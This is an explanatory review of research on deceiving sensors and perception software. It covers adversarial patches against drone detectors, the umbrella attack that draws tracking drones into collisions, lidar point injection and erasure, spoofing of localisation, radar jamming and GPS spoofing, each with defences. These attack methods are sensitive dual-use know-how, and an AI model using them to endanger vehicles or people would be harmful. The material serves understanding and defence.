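The RAND team first measured how much Red gains from knowing about Blue's classifier. The test was purely digital and used small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which Red altered with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Blue's simple classifier got 73% of the unaltered pictures right.

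| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the classifier's trained numbers | 8% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would get 10% right, so Red made the classifier nearly useless even without inside knowledge of it. Secrecy raised Blue's accuracy by only 10 percentage points. When the researchers also blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a rival with a different camera, Blue's accuracy rose by just 2 more points. They suspect the collection of pictures is so uniform that any two classifiers trained on it turn out alike. Red would probably find it harder to imitate a classifier trained on secret military footage.

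Blue might respond by keeping reserve models. It splits its training data into, say, three parts, trains a classifier on each, and uses one while keeping the others in reserve. If Red steals the classifier in use, Blue switches to another that Red doesn't know. But each classifier has learned from only a third of the data. In the test, when Red attacked with no knowledge of the classifier, these classifiers got 10% to 12% right, compared with 18% for a single classifier trained on all the data.

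If Red has stolen the classifier, having a reserve raises Blue's accuracy from 8% to between 10% and 12%. If Red has stolen nothing, splitting the data lowers Blue's accuracy by 6 to 8 points. These figures suggest that a reserve is worth keeping only if Blue thinks the chance of theft is above roughly 60% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend reserve models only when theft is very likely.

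Scrambling the pixels in a secret order before classification made Red's attacks much less effective, but it cut Blue's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%, because convolutional networks depend on which pixels are next to each other.

### A Jeep in the desert

The outdoor trial produced very different results from the digital one. The researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property, through dense foliage and open desert, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, which gave Red an advantage.

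When the team pasted the patches into image files, detection rates fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, with the drone at about 100 feet, the patches made detectors split the Jeep into two objects, so the observer still got an alarm. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A vehicle stays recognisable from farther away than the pattern on it does. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and has an 80-degree field of view. From 30 metres away, each metre of the scene covers about 38 pixels, so a Jeep is about 160 pixels long and a 10-centimetre stripe is 4 pixels wide. From 120 metres, the Jeep is still 40 pixels long, which may be enough to detect it, but the stripe is only about one pixel wide and blurs into its neighbours.

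Zhang and colleagues suggest that the observer exploit this by shrinking and enlarging each image before giving it to detectors trained for different sizes, since one pattern is unlikely to defeat all of them. Red can make the pattern bigger, but they estimate that to work against a distant aircraft it would need to be at least as large as a football field, which might be practical for a bunker but not for a truck.

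They also calculate that even if a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect it every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to plot its course. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent, which favours Blue. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, and detections will tend to come in bunches when the drone changes its angle.

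The trial had weaknesses. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and two were trained on satellite pictures of towns. One often labelled the Jeep a building even without patches. The researchers therefore tested whether the detectors found the vehicle at all, not whether they named it correctly.

### Radar, voices and combined sensors

Zhang and colleagues found little reason for Red to use calculated patterns against the other two sources of data either. For imaging radar, they simulated small metal reflectors placed on vehicles. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but recovered to 56% after they retrained it on pictures with reflectors. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which gives Blue a reason to look more closely.

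For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop software from identifying the speakers in recordings of 100 people talking in Mandarin. The software was right 82% of the time on the original recordings. A calculated alteration, too faint for a listener to notice, reduced this to 70%. Adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated attack, which was originally designed to fool transcription software. The researchers concede that newer attacks on speech software work when played through the air in quiet rooms, and may be close to practical use.

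Their most hopeful advice for Blue is sensor fusion, combining readings from several sensors into one estimate. A printed patch that hides a vehicle from a camera doesn't change its radar echo or radio traffic, so Red would have to defeat all three kinds of sensor at once. The team argued this but didn't test it.

RAND looked at a case in which several sensors failed together. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. By RAND's reading of the accident report, two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among the sensors would have failed too. The software also discarded its record of her movement whenever it reclassified her, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

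A deceiver may be able to fool badly designed fusion software just by making an object's label keep changing, without hiding the object. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps tracking an object even when its label changes.

### The umbrella and the drone

The strongest evidence against RAND's scepticism concerns drones that follow people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, shows how a patterned umbrella made such drones fly towards the person they were following. The University of California, Irvine team points out that US police use tracking drones and criminals use them for stalking, so the person under the umbrella could be a fugitive or a victim.

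A typical tracking drone does not measure distance directly. Its user selects a person on the screen, and the software stores the person's image as a template. In each new frame, the tracker draws a box around whatever best matches the template. If the box gets smaller, the control program treats the person as moving away and flies the drone forward until the box returns to its original size.

The umbrella covers the person with a pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then moves in to make up for a retreat that never happened. Where it stops follows from the fact that an object's size in a picture is proportional to its real size divided by its distance. Let $s_p$ be the size of the person, $s_u$ the size of the umbrella, $d_0$ the original distance, and $r$ the fraction of the umbrella's width that the box covers. The drone stops at the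 distance $d$ where the new box is as large as the old one:

$$\frac{r\,s_u}{d} = \frac{s_p}{d_0} \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_p}\,d_0$$

For example, a drone might start 12 metres from a person who is 1.7 metres tall and holding an umbrella 1.2 metres across. If the drone's tracking box covers 30% of the umbrella, the drone moves to about 2.5 metres away.

For the drone to come closer still, $r$ has to keep falling as it approaches. Xie and colleagues achieved this by simulating the approach and computing one pattern for the whole sequence of distances. As the camera gets nearer and picks up more detail, the tracker settles on smaller and smaller parts of the pattern. A pattern computed without this step tends to keep the tracker on one fixed area, so the drone stops partway.

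The researchers first tested four trackers whose internals they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box had regained its original size. With the progressive pattern, two of the trackers led the drone to within half a metre in every trial, close enough for a collision, but none did without it. Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but the trials started from 6 to 12 metres away, so in some of them the drone was already in range.

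They then flew three commercial drones without access to their software, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already in range | already in range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already in range | already in range | 80% |

A known attack that blinds or misleads a drone's cameras with projected light has a range of roughly six metres. In separate demonstrations, the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. They suspect the Mini 4 Pro never crashed because it checks the tracker's output before acting on it, which the two lighter drones may not do.

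With only ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the printed patterns fooled the commercial drones, and it was not a progressive one, although the progressive design had given perfect results in the laboratory. The pattern that worked had been optimised against a single tracker and happened to look like a standing person, which probably helped it to fool other trackers. In digital tests between known trackers, patterns computed without the progressive step also transferred better, with an average score of 13% against 4%.

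Still, this attack did more than make a detector misread a picture, because the false measurement changed what the drone did, and the person under the umbrella benefited. Bystanders would also find the attack hard to notice. In the researchers' survey of 200 Americans, about 6% found the pattern suspicious, and most saw nothing strange in carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

Software that looks for implausible tracking may not help much either. Xie and colleagues recomputed the pattern to take account of such checks. One check raised an alarm in 61% of cases with the original pattern but in only 3% with the new one. Another still raised an alarm 52% of the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often, so an operator would have to ignore many of its warnings.

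### How well RAND's finding has aged

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects threaten military users less than academic papers imply. Red needs to know a lot, can't control the camera's angle or distance, and can usually hide something more easily another way, such as by putting it under a roof. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples.

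The conclusion has weakened most on the question of distance. RAND was considering aircraft that watch from many kilometres away, but a small strike drone has to fly right up to its target, so for the last few seconds its camera is close enough to make out a pattern. FlyTrap worked well at up to 20 metres, and its effect seemed to extend to 30 or 40, roughly the distance at which RAND's patches stopped working. The two studies therefore found similar limits on range, and differ mainly in which drones they treat as important.

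The argument that combining sensors protects against deception is also weaker for cheap drones. Xie and colleagues note that most tracking drones rely on cameras because cameras are inexpensive and easy to fit. A drone with only one camera can't check what it sees against radar.

Attackers also seem to need less knowledge of the target system than they once appeared to. Liu and colleagues fooled detectors they hadn't used to design their camouflage, and Xie and colleagues fooled commercial products whose software they couldn't inspect. RAND tested flat patches, whereas newer camouflage covers the whole object, and its designers optimise it for many angles.

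Other results support RAND. Camouflage is still less effective outside the simulator, and most of the umbrella patterns failed on commercial drones. Scale is also still a problem. When Yan and colleagues stopped training their clothing pattern at several sizes, its digital success rate fell from 93% to 59%. The 2026 studies also don't show that a patterned vehicle can stay hidden through minutes of video from a moving aircraft.

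RAND's finding therefore still seems right for high-flying aircraft with several sensors, but much less certain for cheap drones that approach with a single camera. It doesn't cover decoys, which the study left for later work.

### Striped trucks, dazzle paint and tyres

In 2026, Russian forces painted conspicuous stripes on some of their trucks, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. The stripes may work simply because they make a truck out of distribution, meaning unlike the pictures the software was trained on. A detector trained on thousands of plain green trucks may give a striped one a lower score even if the stripes aren't adversarial in the technical sense, with their placement calculated to fool it.

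With this approach, the painters don't need a copy of the enemy's detector, but they can't predict the result. If the detector relies on wheels, shadows or the outline of the cab, stripes on the sides may make no difference.

Any one pattern is also likely to work only briefly. Each drone that films a striped truck provides new training pictures, which engineers can label and use to retrain the detector. Zhang and colleagues estimate that once an army knows what is wrong, it needs days to weeks to develop a fix and then only hours to send out the new software. Noticing the problem may take much longer, because the detector raises no alert when it misses a truck. After retraining, the stripes could even help the observer, because if only Russian trucks have them, they become a reliable sign of a Russian truck.

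The painters also have to consider human pilots, who still fly many of the drones and can spot a striped truck more easily than a plain one. Suppose stripes cut the chance that software detects a truck from 80% to 40%, but raise the chance that a human pilot notices it from 50% to 70%. Detection falls by 40 percentage points with software and rises by 20 with people, so the paint helps only if software is searching in more than a third of encounters. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Neither army has published measurements of how often drones find or hit striped trucks compared with plain ones on the same roads.

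The evidence on dazzle paint has a similar gap. During the First World War, the British and Americans painted ships in clashing stripes and angles. The pattern might make a submarine commander misjudge a ship's course and aim his torpedo at the wrong place, though it could not hide the ship. Thousands of ships were painted this way, but the loss figures never showed clearly whether it worked. Britain introduced both dazzle paint and convoys in 1917, and painted ships differed from unpainted ones in size and route, so it is hard to separate the effect of the paint from these other factors.

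The tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked bombers, visible in satellite pictures from 2023, are even harder to interpret. They may have been meant to break up the aircraft's outline and so confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image, or simply to protect the wings from small drones. If the purpose was to confuse image matching, the tyres would work like the stripes, by making a familiar object look unlike the stored or learned examples. We can't tell which explanation is right from a bomber being undamaged, because the tyres may have misled a missile or shielded a wing, or the bomber may not have been attacked at all.

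## How can a sensor be fed a false signal?

A false signal enters at the sensor, before the data reaches the classifier. A better classifier can defeat adversarial camouflage, which exploits classification errors, but even a perfect one will answer "car" if a laser scanner reports 2,000 points in the shape of a car on an empty road. A classifier receives only the reading, so when a real car and a counterfeit one produce the same reading, it has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

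Laser ranging, radar and satellite navigation can all be deceived this way because they calculate distance from a signal's arrival time. Light and radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. A deceiver that controls when a signal arrives therefore controls the distance the sensor reports. How much control it has depends largely on whether it can predict what the sensor will accept.

### False points in a laser scan

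A lidar fires short laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance $d$ to an object follows from the echo time $t$ and the speed of light $c$:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. A pedestrian 40 metres away returns an echo after about 0.27 microseconds. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions, and each echo becomes a point in a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) note in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar, that lidar works by day or night and measures depth better than a camera. Most published attacks target lidars on self-driving cars.

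A basic lidar treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo if it arrives while the receiver is waiting for one. A deceiver can record the lidar's pulse and send it back late, which creates a false point farther away than the deceiver's device. But the copy can't leave before the original arrives, so this method can't create a point closer than the device. To put a false obstacle right in front of a car, the deceiver has to predict when the lidar will fire next. This is possible with older lidars because they fire on a fixed schedule.

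In 2017, researchers could place only about 10 false points in a LiDAR scan. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reported placing 200 within an angle of 10 degrees. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but 60 false ones were enough to make three types of detector report a car about 80% of the time. The detectors had learned from training data that a car partly hidden behind another vehicle returns few points, so they accepted equally few points as a nearby car even when nothing was in front of it.

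Sun and colleagues built a check for this inconsistency, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%. But the check works only if the deceiver cannot draw a complete car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the attacking device's optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. They could draw recognisable cars, people and text. Each point landed within about 10 centimetres of its intended place, though the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. With that many points, a deceiver no longer needs to exploit the detector's weakness in handling hidden cars.

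This result applies to fewer lidars than it seems to. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven models and could place false points in a pattern of their choice on only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 design. Almost all earlier researchers had tested on that model.

Radio interference can also deceive a lidar, by creating false signals directly in its receiving circuit. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used it to inject more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16 lidar, and they could hide an object from 5 metres away without aiming precisely. An optical filter that admits only the lidar's own wavelength wouldn't stop this, because the interference doesn't pass through the optics.

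### Erasing a real object

A deceiver can also use false echoes to hide a real object. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits two ordinary features of lidar systems. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, and many systems discard points very close to the sensor because those measurements are unreliable. The researchers sent a strong false echo that appeared to come from just in front of the lidar. The lidar kept the false echo instead of the real one, and the system then discarded it, leaving no point for that pulse.

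Their attack covered an angle of 45 degrees. The width $w$ of the gap at distance $d$ is

$$w = 2d\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

so at 10 metres an angle $\theta$ of 45 degrees hides about 7.7 metres, enough for several pedestrians side by side. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of cases.

This method also relies on predicting when the lidar will fire. Sato and colleagues found a cruder method that doesn't. They sent pulses more often than the lidar did, so a false pulse reached the receiver during nearly every measurement. Real points jumped to random distances and no longer formed their original shapes. In an outdoor test, the detector from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, missed five cars in front of it for more than ten seconds. The attack leaves a cloud of scattered points, so a well-designed observer could at least notice that something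 is wrong in that direction.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer lidars have two features designed to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so a deceiver has to guess when the next pulse will come. An error of a tenth of a microsecond misplaces its false point by 15 metres. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a particular gap and ignores echoes without that gap.

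Sato and colleagues measured what share of the points in the affected area their flood of pulses removed.

| Lidar | Protection | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 91% |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 25% |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 2% |

Random timing gave little protection against the flood, because an attacker that covers every moment doesn't need to know the right one. The removal rate for the Helios was low mostly because the attack missed much of its unusually tall field of view. In the middle of the view, where cars and people appear, the rate was similar to that of the other sensors.

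Random timing works better against false objects. In simulations based on these measurements, a false car fooled five detector designs 80% to 100% of the time when the lidar had regular timing. With random timing, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered more than the design. One detector design reported the scattered points as a car 10% of the time when trained on Apollo's data and 100% when trained on nuScenes, another driving dataset. The nuScenes version reported a car from as few as 10 points, so it didn't need a convincing shape.

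Fingerprinting, by contrast, worked better against attacks that remove real objects than against those that add false ones. About 100 false points got through on the XT32 because some random pulses happened to have the right gap. In simulation, that many points were enough to suggest a car, and fingerprinting lowered the success of adding false objects by only 3% on average. It lowered the success of removal by 63%, because replacing 100 points on a real car leaves most of the car visible.

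*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that overcame this protection. The attack used knowledge of a lidar's scanning schedule to send many more pulses while the lidar was scanning the targeted area, so more of them matched the fingerprint by chance. On three commercial lidars, it removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

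The team also tested the attacks on a moving car, tracking it from 110 metres away as it drove at 60 km/h. The original flood succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. The version designed to beat fingerprinting succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away, which might leave it room to stop. In a separate test, a car driven by the open-source program Autoware crashed into a dummy car it had failed to detect.

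A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but it needs more pulses. Doubling their number doubles the laser power, which can endanger people's eyes. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, get round this by keeping two pulses and varying their relative strength as well as the gap between them. The lidar accepts a pair only if

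$$|\Delta \hat t - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

where $\Delta t_k$ and $r_k$ are the gap and strength ratio chosen at random for shot $k$, the hats mark the received values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. If a random pair of false pulses had a one in ten chance of matching the gap and, independently, a one in ten chance of matching the ratio, it would pass only once in a hundred attempts.

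In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements survived the flood with this defence, and none survived without it. The result is preliminary because the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so they haven't yet shown it working live on the chip. They also concede that stopping a deceiver who relays the lidar's own pulses would need a different defence, since a faithful copy has the right gap and ratio.

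Rejecting false pulses at the receiver matters because the damage is hard to repair later. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) points out that flooding the sensor turns the point cloud into something close to random noise. Software that receives only the finished points may recognise an attack, but it has little data for recovering a pedestrian.

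### Moving the observer instead of the object

A lidar also helps a vehicle work out its own position. The software compares each new scan with the previous ones or with a stored map, shifting and rotating it until the two fit. In simplified form, it looks for

$$\min_{T}\; \sum_i \big\| T p_i - q_i \big\|^2$$

where $p_i$ is a point in the new scan, $q_i$ is the nearest point on the map, and $T$ is a trial shift and rotation. The best $T$ gives the vehicle's position.

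Some points in a scan matter much more than others for locating a vehicle. In a long, straight corridor, the side walls fix the vehicle's position from left to right, but the scan fits almost as well if it slides a metre forwards. Only a few features, such as a doorway or the far wall, show how far along the corridor the vehicle is. A deceiver that erases those features can shift the estimated position without changing most of the scan.

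*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a score for each place on a route. Its program finds the direction in which the fit is least certain, then checks whether the points that constrain the fit in that direction are close enough together for one device to alter them. In simulation, a removal attack from a location chosen using the score caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random locations.

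They then tested the attack outdoors on a moving ground vehicle with three widely used positioning programs. Removing points produced errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and injecting a false wall produced errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. A car can touch the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, so even the smallest of these errors would be dangerous.

The test favoured the attacker because the vehicle relied on lidar alone and the researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which kept the vehicle from using distant landmarks. But injection was difficult in practice. Although false walls had done more damage than removal in simulation, the device could fill only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers outdoors.

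SLAMSpoof works best in open places, where the important features are close together. On a street with buildings on all sides, the unaltered part of the scan is usually enough to correct the error. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by moving the false wall. Positioning software discards points that have jumped too far since the last scan, but it treats smaller movements as evidence that the vehicle has moved. A false wall that keeps moving slightly less than the limit between scans can therefore build up a large error.

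In simulations on a university campus, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Indoors, with a real VLP-16 lidar, the attack worked nearly every time against three positioning programs. Two of them already combined lidar with motion-sensor readings, which wasn't enough by itself to prevent the attack.

Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the lidar and motion-sensor estimates separate. Motion sensors measure turns and acceleration from inside the vehicle, so laser pulses can't affect them. If the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's speed or direction differs too much from the motion sensors' estimate, the software ignores the lidar until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the check caught 97% of the cases it should have. Position estimates from motion sensors drift, so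 the defence works better against short attacks than long ones. Nagata and colleagues also expect the attack to be less effective against newer lidars with random timing or fingerprints.

### A copied radar pulse

Radar measures distance in the same way with radio waves. A jammer on an aircraft can record an incoming radar pulse, hold it briefly and transmit a copy. One microsecond of delay adds

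$$\Delta d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2} = \frac{300 \times 1}{2} = 150 \text{ metres}$$

of apparent range, with $c$ in metres per microsecond. The copy looks genuine to the radar because it has the shape of the radar's own pulse. Several copies with different delays create a line of false aircraft behind the real one.

The jammer can also lead a radar away from a target it is already tracking. It first sends a copy that is stronger than the real echo and has almost no delay, so that the two overlap. Then it gradually increases the delay. A simple tracker processes only a narrow range of distances around the strongest echo, so it follows the copy. When the jammer switches off, the tracker is monitoring empty sky, perhaps several kilometres behind the aircraft.

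The jammer can easily make its copy stronger than the real echo because the copy travels only one way. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and the copy weakens with the square. If the aircraft doubles its distance from the radar, the echo becomes 16 times weaker and the copy only 4 times weaker. The copy's advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches, and at close range the radar may be able to pick out the real echo again.

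A radar can detect some false echoes by checking whether two measurements of a target's movement agree. A moving aircraft changes both the arrival time and the frequency of the echo. If the arrival times show an object retreating at 150 metres per second but the frequency shift corresponds to an approach at 200, the echo is probably false. A good jammer shifts the frequency of its copied signal to match, so this check catches only careless deception.

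Unpredictable pulses are a stronger defence, for the same reason as with lidar. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, and a jammer 30 kilometres away is used to create a false aircraft at 20 kilometres. The jammer has to wait about 933 microseconds before sending its copy of a pulse, because a copy sent immediately would arrive too late to pass for an echo from 20 kilometres. The delayed copy reaches the radar 133 microseconds after the next pulse and looks like an echo of that pulse. If the radar delays its next pulse by 10 microseconds, the false aircraft appears at 18.5 kilometres instead. When the delay varies from pulse to pulse, the false aircraft jumps about. If the radar also changes the shape of each pulse, an old copy no longer matches the pulse the receiver is set to detect. Copies of the current pulse still work, but only for false targets farther away than the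 jammer.

### When jammer and radar both learn

A radar that can change its frequency and pulse shape has to choose between them, and the jammer has to choose which to attack. Engineers increasingly give both choices to learning programs. A simple program keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of how well each action $a$ works and updates it after each attempt:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

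The reward $r$ might be 1 if the radar detects the target and 0 if it doesn't. $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

An invented example shows what each side should learn. A radar has two frequencies, and a jammer can block one at a time. The table gives the radar's chance of detecting its target.

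| Radar uses | Jammer blocks A | Jammer blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency A | 10% | 90% |
| Frequency B | 60% | 10% |

Frequency A is the better one, but a radar that always uses it will end up with 10% once the jammer notices. Suppose the radar uses A with probability $p$. The jammer can't gain from knowing $p$ if both of its choices leave the radar equally well off:

$$0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$$

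This gives $p \approx 0.38$ and a detection rate of about 41%, whichever frequency the jammer blocks. Choosing the frequency by coin flip would guarantee only 35%. The radar does best by using its better frequency less than half the time, because the jammer has more reason to block it.

Learning programs don't necessarily settle there. If the jammer blocks A, the radar moves to B, the jammer follows, and the cycle can keep repeating. A jammer that learns the pattern in the radar's moves can even block the next one in advance. Some learning rules approach the best mixture on average over many rounds, but a real engagement may end long before then.

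Researchers run most such contests in simulation, where a reported improvement means little unless the opponent was allowed to adapt after the radar finished training. In the example, a radar trained against a jammer that always blocks A learns to use B every time and detects its target 60% of the time. Against a jammer that is still learning, the same radar's detection rate soon drops to 10%.

Learning is usually harder for the jammer, because it can't see the radar's screen and depends on the feedback loop that Daniel and colleagues described. Its only sign of success may be that the radar switches from tracking back to searching, which the radar could fake.

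### Counterfeit satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver only listens. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission, and the receiver works out how far away the satellite is from the signal's delay. The receiver's own clock is too inaccurate for this, so it treats the clock error as another unknown:

$$\rho_i = \|x - s_i\| + c\,b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the apparent distance to satellite $i$, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's position and $b$ is the clock error. The three coordinates of $x$ and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

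A satellite navigation signal travels one way, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres, compared with 150 for a signal that travels out and back. Delaying every signal by the same amount doesn't change the receiver's calculated position, because the calculation treats the shared delay as an error in the receiver's clock. To shift the position 300 metres east, a deceiver has to make signals from satellites low in the east seem to arrive about a microsecond early and those from satellites low in the west about a microsecond late.

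A deceiver can imitate the basic civilian GPS signal because its format is public, so that anyone can build a receiver, and it carries no proof of origin. The deceiver can generate a complete, consistent set of signals for any position. This doesn't take much power, because the real signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are fainter than the background radio noise when they arrive. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, describes GPS spoofing as more mature than the other kinds.

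In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated GPS spoofing on a superyacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The yacht's receiver worked as designed, but the false signals made it show the yacht drifting off course, and the crew responded properly by steering to correct the drift. The chart then showed the yacht on a straight line while it was turning away from its route.

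GPS interference is now common enough to affect airlines. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing GPS signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Jamming, which drowns out the signal without faking one, could account for many of those cases. A successful spoof may cause no loss of signal, so we can't tell from this figure how much spoofing has grown.

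Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered a free authentication service since July 2025. A satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code from its navigation message, then broadcasts the message and the code. It releases the key about half a minute later. The receiver can then check that the key belongs to Galileo's official chain of keys and that the code matches the message. A forger needs the key before its release, because receivers don't accept new codes made with a key that is already public. The receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock, or a forger could make it treat a released key as still secret.

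The service stops a deceiver from inventing false satellite orbits or clock data. It doesn't authenticate a signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance. A deceiver can record genuine Galileo signals and rebroadcast them almost immediately, and their codes will still be valid. If it records them all with one antenna, the receiver calculates the position of that antenna instead of its own. A more capable deceiver can separate the signals and delay each by a different amount to gain some control over the false position.

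Authentication makes this harder, because parts of the signal are no longer predictable. The deceiver can't send those parts early, so it has to pass them on late or guess them as they arrive. A receiver with a stable clock may notice the added delay. One with several antennas can also check the signals' directions, since genuine signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single transmitter all come from one place. Neither authentication nor these checks can restore a signal that a jammer has drowned out. A receiver that falls back on ordinary GPS when Galileo fails the check can still be deceived through GPS.

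## How can a system hide its aims from a rival that watches it?

A rival that detects every object correctly still has to work out what its opponent wants. If it can infer that goal from past behaviour, it can often predict the opponent's next move and prepare for it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a goal, expressed as a score, and finds the behaviour that scores highest. *AI Deception* describes training a system to mislead such an observer as the dual, or mirror image, of inverse reinforcement learning.

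Some of the most detailed mathematics on this problem concerns a radar tracking a hostile drone. The radar adjusts its pulses as the drone manoeuvres, to maximise some measure of tracking quality. The drone has data on its own movements and can measure the radar's pulses. If it can infer from these what the radar is maximising, it can predict how the radar will respond and jam it more effectively. The radar can make this inference harder by deliberately tracking slightly less well than it could.

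### The radar as a shopper

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) borrows a method from economics for checking whether a shopper's purchases at various prices fit any consistent set of tastes. In the radar problem, the drone's actions take the place of the prices, and the radar's responses take the place of the purchases.

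Suppose the drone can swerve sideways or up and down. Its probe $\alpha$ is a pair of numbers for how erratically it moves in each direction. The radar's response $\beta$ is a pair of numbers for how precisely it measures each direction. Precision costs more where the drone moves more erratically, and the radar has a fixed budget:

$$\alpha\cdot\beta = \alpha(1)\,\beta(1) + \alpha(2)\,\beta(2) \le 1$$

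Krishnamurthy derives this limit from a cap on the precision of the radar's tracking program. The radar has to limit its precision because greater precision can make it easier to detect or worsen its tracking of other targets. Setting the limit at 1 is only a choice of units.

The drone sends several probes and records the responses. It then asks whether there is any goal $U$, rising with precision in either direction, that the radar could have been maximising every time. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that such a goal exists exactly when the observer can find numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ that satisfy

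$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s - \beta_t) \quad\text{for every pair of probes } s \text{ and } t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is probe number $t$, $\beta_t$ is the response to it, $u_t$ is the score that the supposed goal gives to that response, and $\lambda_t$ is how much a little extra budget would have raised the score at probe $t$. If response $s$ would have used less of the budget than response $t$ under probe $t$, the right-hand side is negative, so $s$ must have the lower score. Otherwise the radar would have chosen $s$ and used the leftover budget for more precision.

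Two probes are enough to show how the test works. Let $\alpha_1 = (0.5, 1)$ and $\alpha_2 = (1, 0.5)$, so that precision is easier to achieve sideways under the first probe and vertically under the second.

| | Response to $\alpha_1$ | Response to $\alpha_2$ | Cost of the other response at $\alpha_1$ | Cost of the other response at $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
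| Radar B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

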